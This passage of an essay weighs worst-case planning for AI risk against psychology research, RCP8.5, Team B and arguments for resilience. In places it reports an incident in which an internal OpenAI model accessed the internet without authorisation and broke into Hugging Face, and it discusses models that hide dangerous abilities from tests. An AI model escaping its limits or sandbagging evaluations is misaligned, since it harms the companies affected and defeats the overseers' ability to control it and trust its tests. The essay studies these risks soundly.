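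The unclear lines of responsibility would have been easier to fix. The exercise could have produced one written rule requiring staff to pause the run and tell a single named manager whenever a model accessed the internet without authorisation. With that rule, the team that saw this happen in late May would have had someone to tell, and OpenAI would have had about six weeks to work out what its models were doing.

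### What officials have said

Some officials have publicly rejected extreme AI scenarios and others have taken them up, sometimes within months of each other. In February 2025, US vice president JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation would stifle a valuable industry and that America should lead it, but he did not argue that disasters were improbable.

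Three months later Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Douthat's question was a small stress test, and Vance answered it without giving a probability. He accepted the scenario and doubted that a pause would work.

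David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, came closer to dismissing the scenario as improbable. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong to predict that one company's model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, because the leading models were close in performance. This was a reasonable objection to a forecast, and Tadepalli still makes a version of it. But METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that part of the scenario Sacks rejected, in which AI speeds up AI research, may be coming true.

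Other American politicians acted before there was agreement on the odds. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and gather evidence on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control. In Britain, the two ministers' statements of February 2026 on chronic risk and rapid progress had different implications.

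After the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents, Sabin reported. European officials may have less to act on, because the EU's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage, Constantin notes. Rules can omit a scenario because their drafters were thinking mainly about products on sale, even if no official called the scenario improbable.

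The evidence on how often officials dismiss such scenarios is very limited. These are a few remarks by a few people, almost all American or British, and they are well known because they were striking. A politician's speech is also poor evidence of how a department decides what to prepare for. There seems to be no systematic study of officials' statements on extreme AI scenarios, or of how those statements compare with budgets or plans.

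Commentators offer only impressions. Mowshowitz thinks readers would have dismissed the Hugging Face story as "too on the nose" if it had been posted as fiction (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes sceptics who said dangerous AI would need "magic", such as billions of dollars of computing power, which companies later bought. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seemed ready to face the implications even after the attack. Writers who have worried about AI for years are more likely to remember the sceptics who were wrong than those who were right.

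## Does worst-case planning improve decisions or distort them?

Spending an afternoon imagining an escaped model might have helped OpenAI, but that is a guess about one company, made in hindsight. In psychology experiments on similar exercises, people who imagined a failure became less confident in their plan, and in some experiments they also got better at naming what could go wrong. There is much less evidence that people then act differently. Scientists and officials have also sometimes treated an extreme scenario as a prediction, or even a certainty.

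### Imagining that the plan has failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends the best-known exercise of this kind, the premortem, for project teams. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every possible reason, the team pools the reasons, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. This is in effect a small reverse stress test. In one military project's premortem, a previously silent member pointed out that software for planning air campaigns wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field.

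Klein's evidence is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%. But the researchers counted the reasons without judging their quality, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, so the extra reasons could all be worthless.

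A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff compared the quality of answers produced by premortems and ordinary brainstorming. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two methods. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that detonates near its target instead of on contact. Senior academics then scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that planners of the real project behind the exercise had missed. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan* that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the study's statistical tests. This is the strongest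 result in favour of premortems, although the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams.

Other experiments measured confidence in a plan. Collins reports that Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a swine flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan to respond to a security breach by making everyone change their email password within five days. Students who did a premortem, which meant imagining that the plan had failed, lost more confidence than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. The effect was 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no detectable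 difference.

Losing confidence in a plan improves a person's judgment only if they were overconfident. A student who loses confidence in a good plan has become a worse judge of it, and these experiments didn't measure whether the drop in confidence was justified.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made them less confident, but also more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. The researchers found no difference in whether people took action to improve their results. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the result may not apply to a team reviewing a shared plan. But a security manager could easily do the same, blaming an imagined break-in on an unusually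 clever model rather than on the monitoring she had left switched off.

Premortems pose further problems for governments. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security strategy, warn that news of a premortem may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the plan. Participants may also use the exercise to weaken a plan, or to delay it while they try to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That makes it easier for people to be frank, but nobody can check later whether anyone acted on the findings. Even with a written record, British officials left actions from Exercise Alice undone.

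### How one scenario shifts experts' judgement

Student experiments are weak evidence of how managers with real budgets respond to scenarios. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. The participants included freight company executives and government planners, and the agencies said they would use the participants' answers in their planning.

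In the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments, such as a highway or rail line, and how confident they were. They answered beforehand, after a morning discussing one scenario, and after an afternoon comparing all of them. The researchers randomly assigned each expert's morning scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer.

By the end of the day, the experts had changed 55% of their judgements in the first workshop and 69% in the second. Their average confidence hardly changed. In the second workshop, it rose from 81.1% to 81.4%. Of two earlier experiments with students, one found that scenarios reduced confidence and the other found that they increased it.

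The morning session, in which experts saw one scenario, matters more for worst-case planning. Overall, 47% of the judgements they changed afterwards became more favourable to the investment and 53% became less favourable. The share that became more favourable rose to 63% for investments that were useful in the scenario, while the share that became less favourable rose to 69% for those that were wasteful in it. The experts were supposed to be judging the next 30 years, and nobody had told them that their scenario was the most likely. Even so, a few hours with one scenario appears to have shifted their advice towards investments that suited it. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted as useful.

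Experts changed 37% of the judgements they had been certain about beforehand, compared with 71% of judgements overall. A stress test may therefore have the least influence on executives who are most certain that their safeguards work.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and more flexible ways of investing. After they had seen several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. This is moderately encouraging for planners who want to adapt as events unfold. But Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, so some of the change might have come from spending a day with well-informed peers. The experts also weren't accountable for their recommendations.

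None of these experiments tests the label "stress test". Researchers could easily do so by giving three groups of officials the same story about an AI disaster, described to one group as a forecast, to another as a scenario and to the third as a stress test. They would then ask how likely the events are and how much the officials would spend on preparing. If the label works, the stress-test group should choose to spend about as much as the forecast group but rate the disaster as less likely. A disclaimer like the Federal Reserve's is good practice, but its effect will remain unknown until someone runs such an experiment.

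### RCP8.5

Climate science has a well-documented example of people mistaking a worst-case scenario for a forecast. RCP8.5, published in 2011, is a pathway for greenhouse gases that would add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple over the century and coal use rises fivefold.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that RCP8.5's creators chose this climate scenario from the high end of those then available for a world without new climate policy, at around the 90th percentile. Nobody had assigned the scenarios probabilities, so this didn't mean it had a 10% chance of happening. Many people still described it as "business as usual", the future the world was heading for. The paper partly blames poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who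 used them.

The University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* quotes a 2022 report by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, which called high-emissions scenarios "very useful to explore high-end risks" but said researchers should not present them as "business as usual". By then, the scenarios had carried that label for years.

In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues) set out the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment. It left out emissions as high as RCP8.5's, which it said "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" A worst case isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen, but everyone who had called RCP8.5 business as usual had made the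 attack easier.

The mislabelling also distorts estimates of progress. The new medium scenario, based on current policies, leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. The older no-policy scenarios averaged about 3.5°C, so Hausfather and colleagues credit policy and technology with a reduction of roughly 0.7°C. Measured against RCP8.5, the worst case, the reduction would be 1.7°C, more than twice as large.

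Researchers still disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. A critic writing for AEI, a think tank in Washington, complains that climate modellers pick the "highest plausible scenario" without formally assessing plausibility. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that plausibility is subjective, and decline to give probabilities because estimating them requires choices that researchers don't widely share.

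The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* defends the scenario, conceding that such high emissions are unlikely but arguing that it is important for modelling local effects. The physics gives this argument some support. Even with medium emissions, there is about a 2% chance of 4°C or more of warming by 2100, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Under the new high scenario, warming roughly matches that of RCP8.5 by 2150. An engineer's finding that a sea wall would fail under RCP8.5 is still useful, although she should no longer tell the council that current policies lead to that scenario.

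### Team B and the one percent doctrine

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let teams of outside experts use the agency's secret intelligence to produce rival estimates of Soviet strength. This was worth trying because American estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated future Soviet missile forces. The best-known group, usually called Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

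Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms-control official, reviewed the exercise in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). Team B had suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviets had a system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might already have deployed one undetected.

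Team B presented its severe view as a better estimate, and the people who had developed that view also judged how likely it was. They could instead have supposed that there were 500 bombers and asked whether American defences would cope. Pipes still maintained that his team had been right about Soviet military thinking, which is a separate matter from the number of bombers. The CIA's own analysts also overestimated how fast Soviet forces would modernise in those years. Historians disagree about how much Team B contributed to the American arms build-up that followed.

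The term "one percent doctrine" comes from Ron Suskind's 2006 book of that name. Suskind reports that in November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that they were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response".

An official who treats a 1% chance of an attack as certain could justify spending up to 100 times the expected loss to prevent it. This rule is also inconsistent, because a war to prevent the attack might itself have a 1% chance of causing something worse, and the official would have to treat that as certain too.

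Suskind relied heavily on unnamed officials, and it is unclear how far the remark guided policy. Critics often link it to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the evidence suggests that the invasion reflected a failed forecast at least as much as a decision to act on a 1% chance. Cheney and others said publicly that there was no doubt Iraq had banned weapons, and in October 2002 the intelligence agencies estimated with high confidence that it had chemical and biological ones. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

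### Why a vivid story seems likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

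They can't both be right, because every future that contains an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion makes the story more believable by giving a reason for the break in relations, but adding a detail can't make a story more likely. The same thing may happen with AI scenarios. If a model has a 2% chance of escaping this year, and 30% of possible escapes would involve a badly configured server, the chance of an escape involving such a server is 0.6%, though a reader may well find that version more convincing.

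Asking for counts instead of percentages helps. When the researchers asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. A planner could similarly ask forecasters to imagine 1,000 AI companies and estimate how many would have the escape.

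Strong emotion causes a different mistake, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. People focused on the shock and took little notice of its probability. This is the opposite of treating small risks as zero, and one person might do both, depending on how frightening each risk is.

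Sunstein worries that governments will pass bad laws because alarmed voters demand them. But in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he accepts that focusing on the worst outcome can be reasonable when that outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is.

### Four objections about AI

Critics of extreme AI scenarios say that no evidence could ever refute them, because a model that shows a dangerous ability in a test is considered dangerous, and one that doesn't may be hiding it. Team B reasoned in the same way about submarines. The best reply is that a pass should reassure us more when the test is better at catching models that hide an ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden ability. If the test would expose it 80% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%, and someone who doesn't lower her estimate is ignoring the evidence. If the test would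 expose it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 9% after a pass. Testers can estimate the catch rate by training some models to hide an ability and counting how many they find.

A passed test can also create false comfort, as Dexia's did. Among the students who assessed the lockdown plan, those who had done the premortem gained the most confidence after thinking of solutions. Some of that gain may have been a recovery from a lower starting point, but people may also trust a plan too much once they have fixed the problems they thought of. An untested plan would give a planner no better reason for confidence, but she can guard against false comfort by asking someone else to test the revised plan and by reporting the mildest scenario in which it still fails.

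Another complaint is that imagined catastrophes draw attention away from people AI is harming now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted attention on the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did.

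That is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about a government department with four people working on AI, where time spent on one scenario leaves less for others. The department can reduce this conflict by starting with preparations that help with both extreme scenarios and more ordinary failures. An incident hotline, for example, could take reports of an escaped model or of a hospital's AI system sending sick patients home.

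A harder objection to answer is that a remote but enormous harm can seem to justify almost any restriction, including bans that would delay medical research or leave a few companies in control of AI. Supporters of a restriction can reply by stating its break-even probability, above which the restriction is worthwhile, and arguing that the real probability is higher. Judgments about what is remote can change, since an AI model breaking into another company would have seemed remote to many people a few years ago. But the reply fails if nobody can defend a probability on either side of the break-even point. Supporters should also test the restriction against scenarios in which it does damage, such as Barak's story about a ban that helps start an arms race.

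### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is the usual situation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Forecasters can look at how often similar events have happened, but there have been none. They can calculate the chance from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory of AI exists. Or they can rely on personal judgement, but nobody can check whether someone who predicts elections well can also predict extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, because it owes citizens reasons they could reasonably accept.

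*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. It opposes policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that they are hard to enforce and make everyone depend on a small number of companies whose safeguards might fail. It proposes instead to make society more resilient, meaning better able to limit harm and recover from it, whatever form the harm takes.

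Many of their proposals could have come out of a stress test. They recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI against hackers. None of these requires agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. A stress test can show which of them are missing. Without one, "resilience" is a vague goal that a minister could claim to have achieved without checking.

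The two approaches differ over harm that nobody can undo. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack and prepare better for the next one, but people who permanently lose control of AI systems can't learn from the experience. A stress tester would ask how long recovery takes and whether anything makes it impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor think permanent loss of control is speculative and that ordinary safeguards will keep improving along with the technology. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests that AI's abilities aren't advancing slowly, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the rest of society will be slow to adopt AI.

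Their support for competition and the open release of models also relies on a forecast of slow change. They want defenders everywhere to be able to use the models, but acknowledge that such measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government that releases a model's weights can't recall them if the forecast proves wrong. It can adopt the warning systems and incident reporting whichever side is right, so it needs to debate probabilities only when deciding on open releases.
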